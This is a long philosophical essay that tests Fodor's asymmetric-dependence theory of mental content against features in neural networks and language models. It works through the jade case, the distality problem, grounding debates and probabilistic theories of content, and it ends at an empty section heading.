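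The rule is still an amendment, since Fodor's clause contains no such limit, and it doesn't exclude every cause that resembles an electrode. Researchers can design an image that looks like noise to a person but strongly activates a chosen unit. Such an image comes in through the input, so the rule allows it. If it activates F through connections that dogs don't use, breaking the link between dogs and F will leave the image's link intact, and F will fail Fodor's test because of a pattern that would never occur in a photograph. Excluding artificial inputs as well would be unprincipled, because it would also exclude stuffed toys and drawings, which cause some of the ordinary mistakes that a theory of content is supposed to explain.

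### Kinds that the input never separates

Steering is an unwanted cause that doesn't depend on the right one. Two kinds that look exactly alike raise the opposite problem, because each one's link to the symbol depends on the other's. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that people once couldn't tell apart and thought were a single stone, jade. The Stanford Encyclopedia, drawing on Adams and Aizawa and on McLaughlin, asks what the symbol of someone living then would mean on Fodor's theory. It can't mean jadeite, because the theory requires the nephrite link to depend on the jadeite link but not the reverse, and here each depends on the other. The same reasoning rules out nephrite. The symbol can't mean jade either, because breaking the link from jade would break the links from both minerals, and breaking either of those would break the link from jade. Fodor's clauses therefore give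 the symbol no content, although people had been thinking about jade for a very long time.

The symmetry between jadeite and nephrite is exact for a network with fixed inputs, whereas with a brain one can always suspect that some subtle difference between them gets through. F's activation depends only on the input and the weights. Suppose that photographs of jadeite and photographs of nephrite contain the same patterns of pixels in the same proportions. Then the two minerals activate F equally often for any setting of the weights. No edit to the weights can remove one mineral's link to F and keep the other's, so the question of which edit is smallest does not arise.

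Fodor's requirement of an actual cause helps only while the network has been shown just one of the minerals. If every photograph so far showed nephrite, jadeite has never actually caused F, and F may mean nephrite, just as "water" need not mean XYZ for a thinker who has never encountered any. Once the network was shown a photograph of jadeite, it would process it exactly as it processes nephrite, and F would mean neither mineral. As with the two copies of the steered network, the theory makes content depend on an event that leaves no trace in the system.

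An experimenter can break the jadeite and nephrite links separately by changing the stones and leaving the network alone. If all the jadeite were dyed purple, nephrite would still switch F on and jadeite wouldn't, and dyeing the nephrite would do the reverse. Jade might then qualify as F's content, because no jadeite would switch F on if no jade did, but some jade would still switch F on if the jadeite were dyed. This gives the right answer for jade but raises two problems. First, Fodor already had to treat a change in the appearance of all dogs as the wrong way to break a link, and dyeing stones is the same kind of change. Second, the same reasoning would give the unit that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars the disjunctive content cat-face-or-car-front. To accept the result for jade and reject this one, Fodor would need an independent reason for saying that jade is a kind that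 can appear in laws and that the mixture of cat faces and car fronts is not.

Few minerals are as alike as these, but there are many cases of people imitating something. In Putnam's example, both soldiers and people pretending to be soldiers cause the word "soldier". Fodor's theory requires it to be false that soldiers would stop causing the word if pretenders stopped causing it. Putnam thinks successful pretenders will go on causing the word as long as it means soldier. He concludes that in the nearest world where they don't, the word means something else and soldiers don't cause it either. Fodor might describe a world where everyone can infallibly recognise a pretender. Putnam objects that such a world is very far from ours, and that describing it in terms of what people know assumes that they can already refer to things.

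The same problem arises with text in a language model. A veteran and an impostor can both write "I served two years in the infantry", and because the input is identical, no edit to the weights can make a feature respond to one and not the other. Longer texts may differ, because the impostor gets a rank wrong or a later paragraph reveals the lie, and an edit could in principle make the feature use that difference. Before calling a failure a case of jade, a researcher therefore has to find out whether the input lacks the difference or F merely ignores it. The researcher could test this by training a second network only to tell the two kinds apart. If it succeeds on new examples, the input contains the difference. If it fails, that is some evidence that the input lacks the difference, though a better network might still find it.

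Kinds that don't exist raise the same problem without any shared input. In an argument that Uslu presents, Lynne Rudder Baker invented the shunicorn, a small zebra with a horn in the middle of its forehead that looks just like a unicorn. A world where unicorns but not shunicorns cause the "unicorn" symbol seems no nearer than a world where the reverse holds. The two causal links are therefore either independent or mutually dependent, and either way the symbol is left without its content. Uslu falls back on Fodor's answer that "unicorn" is a compound, in this case of "horse" and "horn". Researchers can investigate that claim in a network. A unicorn feature that gets its activation from separate horse and horn features looks like a compound, but Fodor's answer isn't available for one that responds directly to the word "unicorn".

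The rival theories give different results for jade. Under Rupert's, two equally efficient causes produce a tie, and the symbol refers to neither mineral. If nephrite happened to fail to trigger the symbol once and jadeite never failed to, the symbol would refer to jadeite, which is no better. A function-based theory can count both minerals as what the symbol represents, which Fodor's can't. If training included both minerals and responding to either one reduced the network's errors, then F acquired the function of responding to both, and "jade" is a reasonable name for what it represents. This result doesn't depend on a detectable difference between the minerals, but it does require a reason to describe the function as responding to jade, since responding to anything with that green, waxy look would have reduced the errors just as well.

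## Whether text ties a feature to things or only to words

A text-only language model receives a passage as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Such a model might have a feature F that is active on passages about dogs. For F to mean dog on Fodor's theory, it must be a law that dogs cause F to activate. But every causal path from a dog to F runs through someone's writing, so even if writers were always accurate, F might be tied only to their words and not to dogs.

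### From a dog to a feature

The chain begins when someone notices a dog, and Fodor would say a law with exceptions covers this step. But most people who pass a dog in the street write nothing about it, and whether a particular owner posts a story depends on her mood and free time. At most there is a population-level law that where many people live with dogs, some will write about them. Such a law would support the claim that a world without dogs would contain far less text about them, but not a claim about how the text would have differed if one dog had stayed indoors.

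Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, stress that which word people use for a thing is an arbitrary convention. "Awful" has changed its meaning, and "boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean a car's storage space in Britain. If English speakers had settled on "hund" for dogs, they would have written that string, and a feature like F would presumably respond to it instead. Dogs therefore have no lawful link to the letters d-o-g, though they may have one to whatever word the local community uses for them.

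What ends up in the training data depends on which websites were online and what a company's filters removed. Software then splits the text into tokens by a fixed rule. Training also follows a fixed procedure, but it starts from random weights. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, raises the possible objection that theories of reference that look only at causes outside the model can't account for the influence of this random start. Two runs on identical text may put the response to dogs in different neurons or spread it over several. At most, there could be a law that training on such text tends to produce some feature that responds to passages about dogs.

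A chain with accidental steps can still support a law. Thousands of writers, each with their own reasons for writing, could make up the mechanism behind it, much as thousands of separate purchases make up the demand for a product. But Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, objects that Fodor's position requires too many properties to figure in laws, and text makes this objection more pressing. A model may well have a feature for passages about divorce settlements. That feature can mean divorce settlement only if being a divorce settlement is a property that can appear in a law of nature, which is harder to accept than the same claim about being a dog, since dogs at least look and smell alike.

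### Training and use

If dogs had never had tails, writers would not have described dogs wagging them, and a model trained on that writing would not have learned to connect dogs with tails. F's weights might then have been different. If dogs lost their tails tomorrow, anyone who looked at a dog would notice immediately, and reports would be in print within hours, but F's weights would not change because training is over. The change could affect only the weights of a later model trained on newer text, perhaps a year afterwards.

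The causal chain that shaped F therefore can't provide the dependence Fodor requires, which must hold between links at the same time. If dogs stopped influencing writers today, F would still respond to the word "dog" tomorrow as it did before. Putnam's argument about past speakers, from his lecture in the Gifford Archives, applies almost literally here, since the training data is the past behaviour of English speakers. That data contributes to every activation of F, so when an experimenter varies only the input, it is a background condition, like the electricity supply.

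Fodor makes the same demand through an analogy in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), which Brook and Stainton (1997) describe in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*. Nearly everything that looks like a dollar bill is one, because the police stamp out counterfeiting. Fodor wanted a similar mechanism to keep a thinker's symbols matched to their contents, and he insisted that it be at work now, which rules out evolution. Training is ruled out for F for the same reason, because it is over. The mechanism at work now is the habit users have of typing "dog" when they have dogs in mind.

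The relevant causal chain is the one that activates F today, when someone sees a dog and types "a dog followed me home". This supports a conditional much like Fodor's. The dog next door would have activated F if someone had seen it and typed about it, just as it would have caused a person's symbol if it had wandered into view. But typing requires a person who wants to tell the model something, whereas light reaches an eye without anyone's decision. A law with that many conditions is weak, though it may be no weaker than other laws about human behaviour.

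Brook and Stainton also complain that Fodor treated a causal notion of information and a lawful one as roughly equivalent. In text, either can easily occur without the other. The sentence "Laika orbited the Earth" traces back causally to one particular dog, but there is no law that such a dog produces such a sentence. A stray that nobody has ever mentioned has had no causal contact with any model, yet a law about dogs would cover it. Fodor's theory requires a lawful connection, but the history of who wrote what mostly provides causal ones.

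### The image between the dog and the symbol

Even if a perfect law ran from dogs through typists to F, F might still mean the word "dog", which is the nearer cause. This is the distality problem, which philosophers first raised about perception. Suppose a thinker detects dogs only by sight and, unrealistically, that every dog casts the same kind of image on her retina. Dogs cause the image, and the image causes her symbol.

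According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if an injury stops the image from causing the symbol, dogs stop causing it at the same moment, but if dogs change their appearance, only the dog link breaks, and the old image would still cause the symbol. The dog link therefore depends asymmetrically and synchronically on the image link. By Fodor's clauses, the symbol means the image and not the dog.

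Fodor answered in 1990 that real thinkers have no single image of this kind. A dog barking behind a fence, a dog asleep on a rug and a dog pressing its wet nose into someone's hand produce different patterns of stimulation. If a thinker stopped responding to any one pattern, dogs would still cause her symbol through the others. The link between dogs and the symbol therefore doesn't depend on any particular pattern, and no pattern can replace dog as the content. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, find two reasons in Fodor's chapter for denying that symbols mean nearby stimulation, and they dispute his reasoning.

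The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that if there are many patterns, no link is fundamental. The sight of a dog and the sound of a bark cause the symbol independently, since the sight would still cause it in a deaf thinker. Neither of these links depends on the link between dogs and the symbol, because dogs could come to look and sound different while the old sights and sounds still caused the symbol. Fodor's theory needs one link on which all the others depend. Without one, the symbol has no content under his clauses, and the same would be true of nearly every symbol caused through the senses.

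### A model with a finite vocabulary

A language model can contain the single-image case that the encyclopedia calls unrealistic. Suppose F responds only to the token for "dog". If an engineer breaks that response, dogs can't activate F. If English speakers start calling dogs something else, the token still activates F. By Fodor's clauses, F doesn't mean dog, and the word "dog" is a better candidate for its meaning. That seems correct, since F ignores every other way of mentioning a dog.

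A feature that also responds to the German "Hund" is more like the thinker who both sees and hears. The table is based on the assumption that only these two words activate F.

| What breaks | Does "dog" activate F? | Does "Hund" activate F? | Do dogs activate F, through writers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F's response to "dog" | No | Yes | Yes, through German |
| F's response to "Hund" | Yes | No | Yes, through English |
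| The use of both words for dogs | Yes | Yes | No |

F's link to dogs survives the loss of its link to either word, as Fodor's answer requires. But each word's link also survives the loss of either of the other two, so no link is fundamental and F has no content on Fodor's theory.

A critic might propose that the symbol means the whole disjunction of nearer causes (this sight or that sound or this word). Fodor's defenders can reply that, for people, the list has no end. Margolis (1998) explains in *How to Acquire a Concept* that Fodor allowed a thinker's beliefs to help sustain the link between a symbol and its object, as long as the beliefs weren't part of the symbol's meaning. A physicist can detect protons because she knows what a certain experiment shows. Similarly, someone's beliefs can lead them from an empty bowl, a chewed slipper or a neighbour's complaint to the thought of a dog,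 and new beliefs will add more causes to the list.

That reply fails for a model with a finite vocabulary. With 50,000 possible tokens and passages of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10 to the power of 4,699 possible inputs. F is active on some of them, and those inputs form a finite list, L, although nobody could write it down. If F stopped responding to the inputs on L, dogs could no longer activate it. But if people stopped writing about dogs, the inputs on L would still activate F whenever someone supplied them. So the link from dogs to F depends asymmetrically on the link from L to F.

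A defender should say that L is not a kind that can appear in a law. As far as we know, its members have nothing in common except that they activate F, and it is not a law of nature that F is active on the inputs that activate it. I think this is a good reply if L's members really have nothing else in common. But if L consists mostly of passages about dogs, the critic has a better candidate for F's content, namely text about dogs. The word "about" doesn't make this proposal circular, as long as text gets its content from writers' thoughts and those thoughts get their content first.

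How the dog link breaks determines whether it depends on this text link. If people stop writing about dogs, any passage about dogs would still activate F, so F means text about dogs. If people keep writing but use "dog" for cats and a new word for dogs, passages about dogs no longer activate F, so both links break together. Fodor's theory needs a reason to prefer one of these breaks, and F doesn't mean dog under either.

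### Adding images

Most widely used models now take images as well as text, and a photograph connects a model to a dog more directly than a sentence does. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from Dennis Stampe, an early defender of causal theories. A photograph of one of two identical twins is of Judy and not Trudy because Judy was the one involved in producing it, however alike they look. A photograph also depends on the details of its subject. If the dog had been fatter, the picture would have shown a fatter dog, whereas the dog's owner might have typed "dog" either way.

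Some features respond to both a word and pictures of the thing it names. Such a feature for dogs can't mean text about dogs, because pictures would still activate it if it stopped responding to text. Fodor's answer is therefore available again, and so is the rejoinder. The picture link and the word link are independent of each other and of the dog link, so none of them is fundamental. Adding images therefore changes what F means from text to nothing, at least under Fodor's clauses.

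There may also be a common cause inside the model. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes models that encode text and images in one shared space, where a picture of a dog and its caption lie close together. Suppose F receives all its input through an earlier direction G in that space. If the connection from G to F breaks, neither words nor pictures activate F, but G could still activate F if words and pictures stopped activating G. G then has the same role as the single retinal image, and F would mean a state of the network. Fodor could block this result by requiring contents to lie outside the system, a restriction he can state without referring to meaning. But words and photographs also lie outside the system, so the restriction isn't enough to make F mean dogs.

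### Experts as instruments

People also depend on other people's words for much of what they think about. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, although his word "elm" applied only to elms. He concluded that a community divides the labour of meaning, with some speakers knowing how to recognise elms and the others relying on them. In *The Elm and the Expert*, Fodor accepted that people rely on experts but denied that this reliance is part of what "elm" means.

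Lee (1995), in his review of *The Elm and the Expert*, reports that Fodor compared consulting an expert to running an experiment. Someone who asks a botanist about a tree knowingly puts himself in a situation where he should come to believe it is an elm if and only if it is one. The botanist is an instrument, like litmus paper. Margolis says that mechanisms of this sort can sustain the law between a symbol and its object. When the tree is an elm, the botanist says "elm" and the enquirer thinks elm, but he would have thought beech if it had been a beech, even though the two trees look the same to him.

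A botanist whose articles are in the training data can't serve a model in this way, because she isn't looking at the tree in a user's garden and would have written the same articles whichever tree stood there. But her articles can give the model something like the physicist's knowledge of protons. If they mention that an elm leaf is lopsided at the base, a user who types that description may activate the model's elm feature without knowing the word "elm". He would have typed a different description if he had been holding a beech leaf. The user is then the instrument, and past writers have supplied the knowledge needed to interpret his report. A user who is a botanist can type "this is an elm".

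A model that only receives text doesn't choose its experts, whereas the enquirer can pick a botanist with a good reputation and check her answer in a field guide. But if relying on experts is no part of meaning, neither is choosing them well. Choosing well helps explain why the link is reliable, but Fodor's theory requires only the link. Many systems now also search the web or use other tools, which lets them seek out a source much as the enquirer does. In a later post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content then belongs to the model or to the whole arrangement.

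Treating experts as instruments doesn't solve the distality problem, because the expert's word is a nearer cause than the thing it names. Suppose all botanists agreed overnight to swap the words "elm" and "beech". An elm would then make a botanist say "beech", which would make the enquirer think beech, while the word "elm" would still make the enquirer think elm. As long as he has no other way to detect elms, his link to them depends on his link to the word, but not the other way round. So if this dependence shows that F is about words, it also shows that his thoughts are about words. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people learn about quarks and ancient cities through similarly indirect chains.

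The enquirer may eventually read about the swap and adjust, whereas a model with fixed weights can adjust only while an explanation of the swap remains in its input. This difference may be why the enquirer seems to be thinking about the trees and the model only about the words. But Fodor can't appeal to it, because it appears only after the swap, and he required the dependence between the links to hold at a single time.

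### What reference might rest on instead

Most of the debate about whether language models refer to things does not use asymmetric dependence. It begins with a puzzle from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that contains only Chinese. Each entry explains characters with more characters, so it is hard to see how the learner could ever connect any of them to actual things, such as dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière adapted the puzzle to neural networks, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. They distinguish five things that researchers have called grounding and argue that the central one is referential grounding, the relation between a representation and what it represents.

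They propose two conditions for an internal state to be tied to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain, and a process such as training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system. They think text can meet the first condition because the people who write it live in the world. For the second, they rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot's answers more helpful and accurate. An answer's accuracy depends on how things are, so a state that survives because it helps produce accurate answers has the function of tracking those things. On this account, image input is not necessary. It is not sufficient either, because a model that receives pixels might have learned to track only patterns of pixels.

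In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) state the information condition as the requirement that things of a kind reliably cause the state, which is nearly Fodor's first clause. They then use function to explain error, where Fodor used asymmetric dependence. Function may also help with distality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, functions favour objects over sensory images because objects are what matter to an organism. But the token is what matters in next-token prediction, so the same reasoning favours text as the content of a model's features, at least until fine-tuning.

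How far fine-tuning changes this depends on who judges the answers. Judges who share a false belief will reward answers that agree with it, so the function they select for is agreement with them. Coelho Mollo and Millière have a stronger case in board games, where the rules and the position settle which moves are legal, whatever anyone believes. They suggest, more tentatively, that a model trained only to predict legal moves may come to track the position on the board because this improves its predictions.

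Søgaard objects to any view on which only fine-tuned chatbots can refer. Suppose a model is already so good that fine-tuning leaves its weights unchanged. On such a view, an identical copy that was never fine-tuned would lack reference, although the two models compute exactly the same thing. Fodor's requirement of an actual cause had the same consequence for the two copies of a steered network. Anyone who bases content on history has to accept some cases like this, but they are harder to accept for models than for people, because engineers copy models all the time.

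Other philosophers rely on history without function. Saul Kripke held that a name refers through a chain of uses going back to an initial naming, so speakers can refer to its bearer while knowing almost nothing about it. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that models join such chains through training, which preserves the reference words had in the training data. He argues this for proper names and for a much wider class he calls paradigm terms, and he assumes that models have no mental states like ours. His claim concerns the words a model produces, so "dog" in its output could refer to dogs even if no feature inside the model meant dog. The claim also doesn't require dogs to have any lawful influence on the model today.

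An inherited chain of uses can't explain how a new name refers. Millière and Buckner discuss a problem from Lederman and Mahowald (2024), who observe that models seem able to draw a picture out of typed characters and introduce names for its parts. No earlier writer used those names for those parts, so the model can't have inherited their reference. Lederman and Mahowald respond that if attributing intentions to a model best explains its behaviour, the model has those intentions. This goes well beyond inheritance, and it explains the new name's reference by a state that already has content, which Fodor wanted to avoid.

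Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, bases meaning on public language. He thinks it is a mistake to test models against theories of mental content, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do, and implausible that models are sources of mental content at all. Words in a shared language get their meaning in part from a system that existed before any particular speaker used them. He applies Gareth Evans's account of naming practices, in which some people, the producers, know the bearer of a name and keep the practice going. A model can't be a producer, but it can use the name, as most people use the names of strangers. He also applies Ruth Millikan's theory, which explains the meaning of words by their function. Both applications support the view that the model's words are meaningful, but this doesn't establish whether F is about dogs.

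Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that outside facts help to determine reference, but they argue that a speaker's intentions are needed too. "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose Sita says it believing she has seen the animal, and the object turns out to be a baseball bat. What she said seems false, even if everyone present took her to mean the baseball bat, so her intention must have settled which kind of bat she was talking about. They add Kripke's own example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. Without an intention to use the name as others do, the speaker doesn't inherit its reference. They conclude that models' outputs are meaningless because models have no such intentions.

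According to Millière and Buckner, Koch's reply is that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because engineers build the model to continue the patterns of earlier use. That seems enough to exclude the aardvark, but it doesn't by itself determine which kind of bat a sentence is about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in the model could determine this, because the model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind is meant. But the vector is the same only where the text enters the model. As Grindrod explains, later layers replace each word's vector with one that depends on the surrounding words, so a feature could respond to the animal and not to the sports equipment.

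They also object that a network of the same design could process proteins or brain scans, and that nothing in its vectors indicates that they encode language. This would not have troubled Fodor, because his theory doesn't require a symbol to carry a label identifying its source. The objection may still count against the claim that a model intends to say something.

Søgaard thinks that both internal structure and outside causes can ground reference. Colour words may refer because a model arranges them much as colours are arranged, and proper names because the model belongs to a chain of speakers. As evidence for the role of structure, he cites researchers who matched words across languages without a dictionary, by aligning the geometry of the words' vectors. He infers that the models have at least a weak form of reference, to some representation of the world if not to the world itself. The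 two geometries might match because speakers of both languages live with dogs, or because they tell similar stories about them. On either explanation, "dog" could keep its place among the other words even if dogs stopped causing anyone to write it.

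## What co-occurrence statistics can and cannot settle

The word vectors that researchers matched across languages come from how often words appear together. We can easily collect similar statistics for a feature F by measuring how often F is on when the input shows a dog, and how often the input shows a dog when F is on. If these probabilities determined what F means, we could learn its meaning without breaking any links between inputs and F.

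Fodor thought that probabilities favoured the wrong content, because a symbol that both dogs and foxes cause correlates better with dogs-or-foxes than with dogs. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, point out that Fodor used "correlation" to mean a single conditional probability, the probability of a dog given the symbol. In statistics, correlation also depends on the dogs and foxes that don't cause the symbol. Suppose a thinker meets 100 dogs, 1,000 foxes and 900 other animals, and the symbol occurs for 90 of the dogs, 10 of the foxes and nothing else. Pearson's correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, is then about 0.89 between the symbol and dogs, but only 0.21 between the symbol and dogs-or-foxes. So Fodor's argument works against theories that use the probability he used, but other statistical theories must be assessed separately.

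### Eight rules and two problems

Roche and Sober call a theory purely probabilistic if it determines content only from a list of possible causes and the probabilities that relate those causes to the symbol. The probabilities have to be objective, like long-run frequencies, because degrees of belief already have content. They write about perceptual beliefs, but their formulas apply equally well to a network's features. Here, P(F given X) means the probability that feature F is on when X is present.

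They state the disjunction problem for two kinds of cause, X and Y, that meet these conditions:

- X and Y never occur together, and the probability that one or the other occurs is above 0 and below 1;
- F is sometimes on when X is present and sometimes on when Y is present.

We assume that F means X, Y or X-or-Y. A theory solves the problem if, for at least one set of probabilities, it implies that F means X rather than Y or X-or-Y.

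The distality problem arises when a distant cause D produces X, X produces a nearer cause N, and N turns F on. Each step raises the probability of every later one. Each step also "screens off" earlier steps from later ones, so once we know whether N occurred, learning whether X occurred doesn't change the probability of F. A theory solves the problem only if it implies, for at least one set of probabilities, that F represents X rather than D or N.

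These tests are lenient because a theory can pass with a single set of probabilities, however unrealistic. Passing is therefore only a minor success, but a theory that fails gives the wrong answer whatever the probabilities are. Roche and Sober call the task of passing both tests the hard problem and apply it to eight basic rules.

| Rule | F means X if and only if | Solves the disjunction problem? | Solves the distality problem? |
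|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | P(X given F) = 1 | No | No |
| T2 | P(F given X) = 1 | Yes | No |
| T3 | P(X given F) is greater than P(X) | Yes | No |
| T4 | P(F given X) is greater than P(F) | Yes | No |
| T5 | P(X given F) is higher than for any other candidate | No | Yes |
| T6 | P(F given X) is higher than for any other candidate | Yes | No |
| T7 | P(X given F) − P(X) is higher than for any other candidate | Yes | No |
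| T8 | P(F given X) − P(F) is higher than for any other candidate | Yes | No |

Roche and Sober treat T3 and T4 as one theory, because X raises the probability of F exactly when F raises the probability of X. That leaves seven by their count. But T6 and T8 are also equivalent, although Roche and Sober deny it. T8 subtracts the same number, P(F), from every candidate's score, which can't change which candidate scores highest. So there are six theories, though this correction doesn't affect the paper's main result.

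They give one set of probabilities for which most of the rules solve the disjunction problem. Here are those probabilities as rounded counts out of 1,000 occasions, with dogs and foxes in place of X and Y.

| What is present | F on | F off |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 175 | 0 |
| Fox | 97 | 552 |
| Neither | 175 | 1 |

F is on for every dog, about 15% of foxes, and about 33% of dogs and foxes combined, so T2, T6 and T8 give the answer dog. Dogs are present on 17.5% of all occasions but on 39% of those when F is on. The figure falls from 82% to 61% for dogs-or-foxes and from 65% to 22% for foxes, so T3, T4 and T7 also give the answer dog. T5 gives dog-or-fox, because 61% is more than 39%. T5 will always favour the disjunction, since a dog or a fox is present whenever a dog is.

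The distality problem defeats T6 however the probabilities are chosen. Because N screens off X,

P(F given X) = P(F given N) × P(N given X) + P(F given not N) × P(not N given X).

P(F given dog) is a weighted average of P(F given N) and P(F given not N). Since N makes F more likely, P(F given N) is the larger of the two, so the average can't exceed it. Suppose N is an image that dogs produce 90% of the time, and F is on in 80% of cases with the image and 10% of cases without it. Then P(F given dog) is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, which is less than the 0.8 for the image. T6's answer is therefore the image. In a network with fixed weights, the screening off is exact because the pixels determine whether F is on, whatever was in front of the camera.

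T5 avoids this result for a reason that resembles Fodor's answer to the distality problem. If dogs produce many images, then when F is on, a dog may be more likely to be present than any one of the images. But a dog need not be more likely to be present than the disjunction of all the images, and T5 fails to solve the disjunction problem anyway.

Combining the conditions doesn't solve the hard problem. Roche and Sober form 120 theories by requiring two or more of the conditions at once, and another 120 by accepting any one of two or more conditions. With the duplicate removed, there are at most 57 of each. A theory that requires several conditions can't choose X over X-or-Y if it includes T5, and can't choose X over N if it includes T2, T6, T7 or T8. The only other combination is T1 with T3/T4, which fails because T1 requires that F never be on without X, whereas the disjunction problem assumes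 that F is sometimes on with Y. A theory that accepts any one of several conditions accepts every unwanted content that any of them accepts. T5 accepts X-or-Y, and T3/T4, T6, T7 and T8 all accept N. The only theory left is "T1 or T2", under which X can qualify only if N does too.

### Three ways to save a statistical theory

A defender could offer a rule as only a sufficient condition for content, or only a necessary one. Roche and Sober answer that a merely sufficient condition can't rule out other contents. Even if F meets the condition for dog, F might also mean dog-or-fox. Treating the rules as merely necessary conditions gives the same results as in the table of rules.

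Fodor's theory also gives only a sufficient condition, so it needs the extra assumption that a simple symbol has one content. He can make that assumption safely because two links can't each depend asymmetrically on the other, so no two contents could both satisfy his clauses. T1 doesn't rule out a second content in this way, because whenever P(dog given F) is 1, P(dog-or-fox given F) is also 1.

The next response is to replace the rules with a better measure of association. Pearson's coefficient gave the right answer for the 2,000 animals, but it doesn't solve the distality problem, because the nearer cause always correlates more strongly with F. Mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, has the same fault. When N screens off X from F, F can't share more information with X than with N, by the data processing inequality.

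The third response keeps the idea behind T7 but measures the gain in probability differently. Their example, T11, scores each candidate by P(X given F)² − P(X)². In the case with 1,000 occasions, dog scores about 0.12 and dog-or-fox about −0.31. In their distality case, X scores 0.393, N scores 0.377 and D scores 0.277. They find this response the most promising because T11 solves both problems, which shows that the hard problem doesn't defeat every possible purely probabilistic theory. They don't think T11 is correct, and they ask why anyone should square the probabilities instead of cubing them.

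T11 also fails a stricter test. In the case with 1,000 occasions, F is on about 45% of the time overall but only 15% when a fox is present, so foxes make F less likely, whereas foxes that people mistake for dogs ought to make it more likely. If both dogs and foxes raise the probability of F, dog-or-fox always gets a higher T11 score than dog. T3/T4 and T7 fail under this condition too. T7's score for dog-or-fox is the sum of its scores for dog and for fox, which are now both positive. T6 still passes, because F's rate for dogs-or-foxes is an average of its rates for dogs and for foxes, so it can't exceed the higher one.

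### Two networks with the same probabilities

Roche and Sober's results don't refute Fodor's theory, which they don't target. Fodor appeals to dependence between laws, meaning which links would remain if others were broken. Probabilities of what actually happens don't include this information, as an invented example can show.

Suppose two networks, A and B, process the same 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show dogs, 100 show foxes and 800 show neither. In network A, a dog-shape detector turns feature F on. The detector responds to 90 of the dogs and to 30 foxes photographed at dusk. In network B, one detector responds to the same 90 dogs and no foxes, another to the same 30 foxes and no dogs, and either one turns F on. In both networks, P(F given dog) = 0.9 and P(F given fox) = 0.3, and F is on for exactly the same photographs.

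Foxes reach F by the dogs' route in A and by a separate route in B, so cutting the dogs' route would stop the foxes only in A. A purely probabilistic theory has to treat the two networks alike. The rules disagree about what F means, but each gives the same answer for A as for B:

- By T6, F means dog, because 0.9 is higher than the 0.3 for foxes and the 0.6 for dogs-or-foxes.
- By T1 and T5, F means dog-or-fox, because one or the other is present whenever F is on.
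- By T7, F also means dog-or-fox, which gains 0.80 in probability when F is on, while dog gains 0.65.
- By T2, F means none of the three.

Recording the detectors' activity as well would reveal the difference here, but not in every case. Suppose each network contains all three detectors, but only the shared dog-shape detector connects to F in A, and only the two separate ones do in B. Every unit now has the same activity in both networks for every photograph, so no statistics about activity can distinguish the networks. That would require inspecting or changing the connections.

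This leaves open whether probabilities can be evidence about content without fixing it. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, distinguish what makes a state mean X from what counts as evidence that it means X. To assess the evidence, they use the Akaike Information Criterion, a score that rewards a hypothesis for fitting the data and penalises it for each adjustable parameter. They argue that a simple hypothesis on which an organism sometimes makes mistakes may predict better than a complicated one on which it never does. That could be a reason to prefer "F means dog, with some errors" to a long disjunction that covers every case. But the reason would apply equally to both networks, since their data about photographs and F are the same.

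### The most efficient cause

T6 resembles the Best Test Theory, on which a term refers to the natural kind whose members most efficiently cause it. *The Best Test Theory of Extension* (Rupert, 1999) measures efficiency by a term's success rate for a kind, which is the number of times the kind's members have caused that term divided by the number of times they have caused any term. If we treat a network's features as its terms, and every photograph turns on at least one feature, then F's success rate is 90/100 = 0.9 for dogs and 30/100 = 0.3 for foxes. F therefore refers to dogs in both networks, and its 30 responses to foxes are errors.

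The success rates equal the conditional probabilities only because every photograph activated at least one feature. If the other 70 fox photographs had been too dark to activate any feature, the success rate for foxes would be 30/30 = 1 and F would refer to foxes, although P(F given fox) would still be 0.3.

Rupert's denominator also helps exclude causes that contribute to everything. His example is a person's heart, without which the person would have no thoughts. Similarly, a network's electricity supply contributed to the activation of some feature for all 1,000 photographs, but to F's activation for only 120, so its success rate is 0.12. Rupert's theory excludes electricity by the same comparison that excludes foxes, without the extra rule that Fodor's clauses needed.

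The verdict depends heavily on the restriction to natural kinds. The class of all the dogs and the 30 foxes at dusk has a rate of 120/130, or about 0.92, which is higher than the rate for dogs alone. The class of the 90 dogs that turned F on has a rate of 1. Rupert excludes such classes because they have no use in the sciences, like the class of objects that have ever shattered a car's windscreen. He also argues that psychologists can explain more when they take terms for natural kinds to refer to uniform kinds.

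He does allow two natural kinds to share a term if their rates are nearly equal and no other kind comes close. This improves on the bare principle, which leaves a term without a referent when two kinds tie. On the fuller version, if someone can't tell jadeite from nephrite, their symbol refers to both, even if one mineral once failed to cause it.

Fodor and Rupert disagree about network B. Under Fodor's clauses, F doesn't mean dog, because foxes are an independent cause of it. Under Rupert's theory, F does refer to dogs, and every response to a fox is a mistake, even though B has a detector that responds only to foxes. It is hard to accept that these responses are mistakes, because foxes don't turn F on in B by being taken for dogs. Rupert counts only actual encounters, though he leaves open whether hypothetical ones should sometimes count. Adding them wouldn't distinguish A from B if both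 networks would respond alike to every possible photograph.

### What varied text can add

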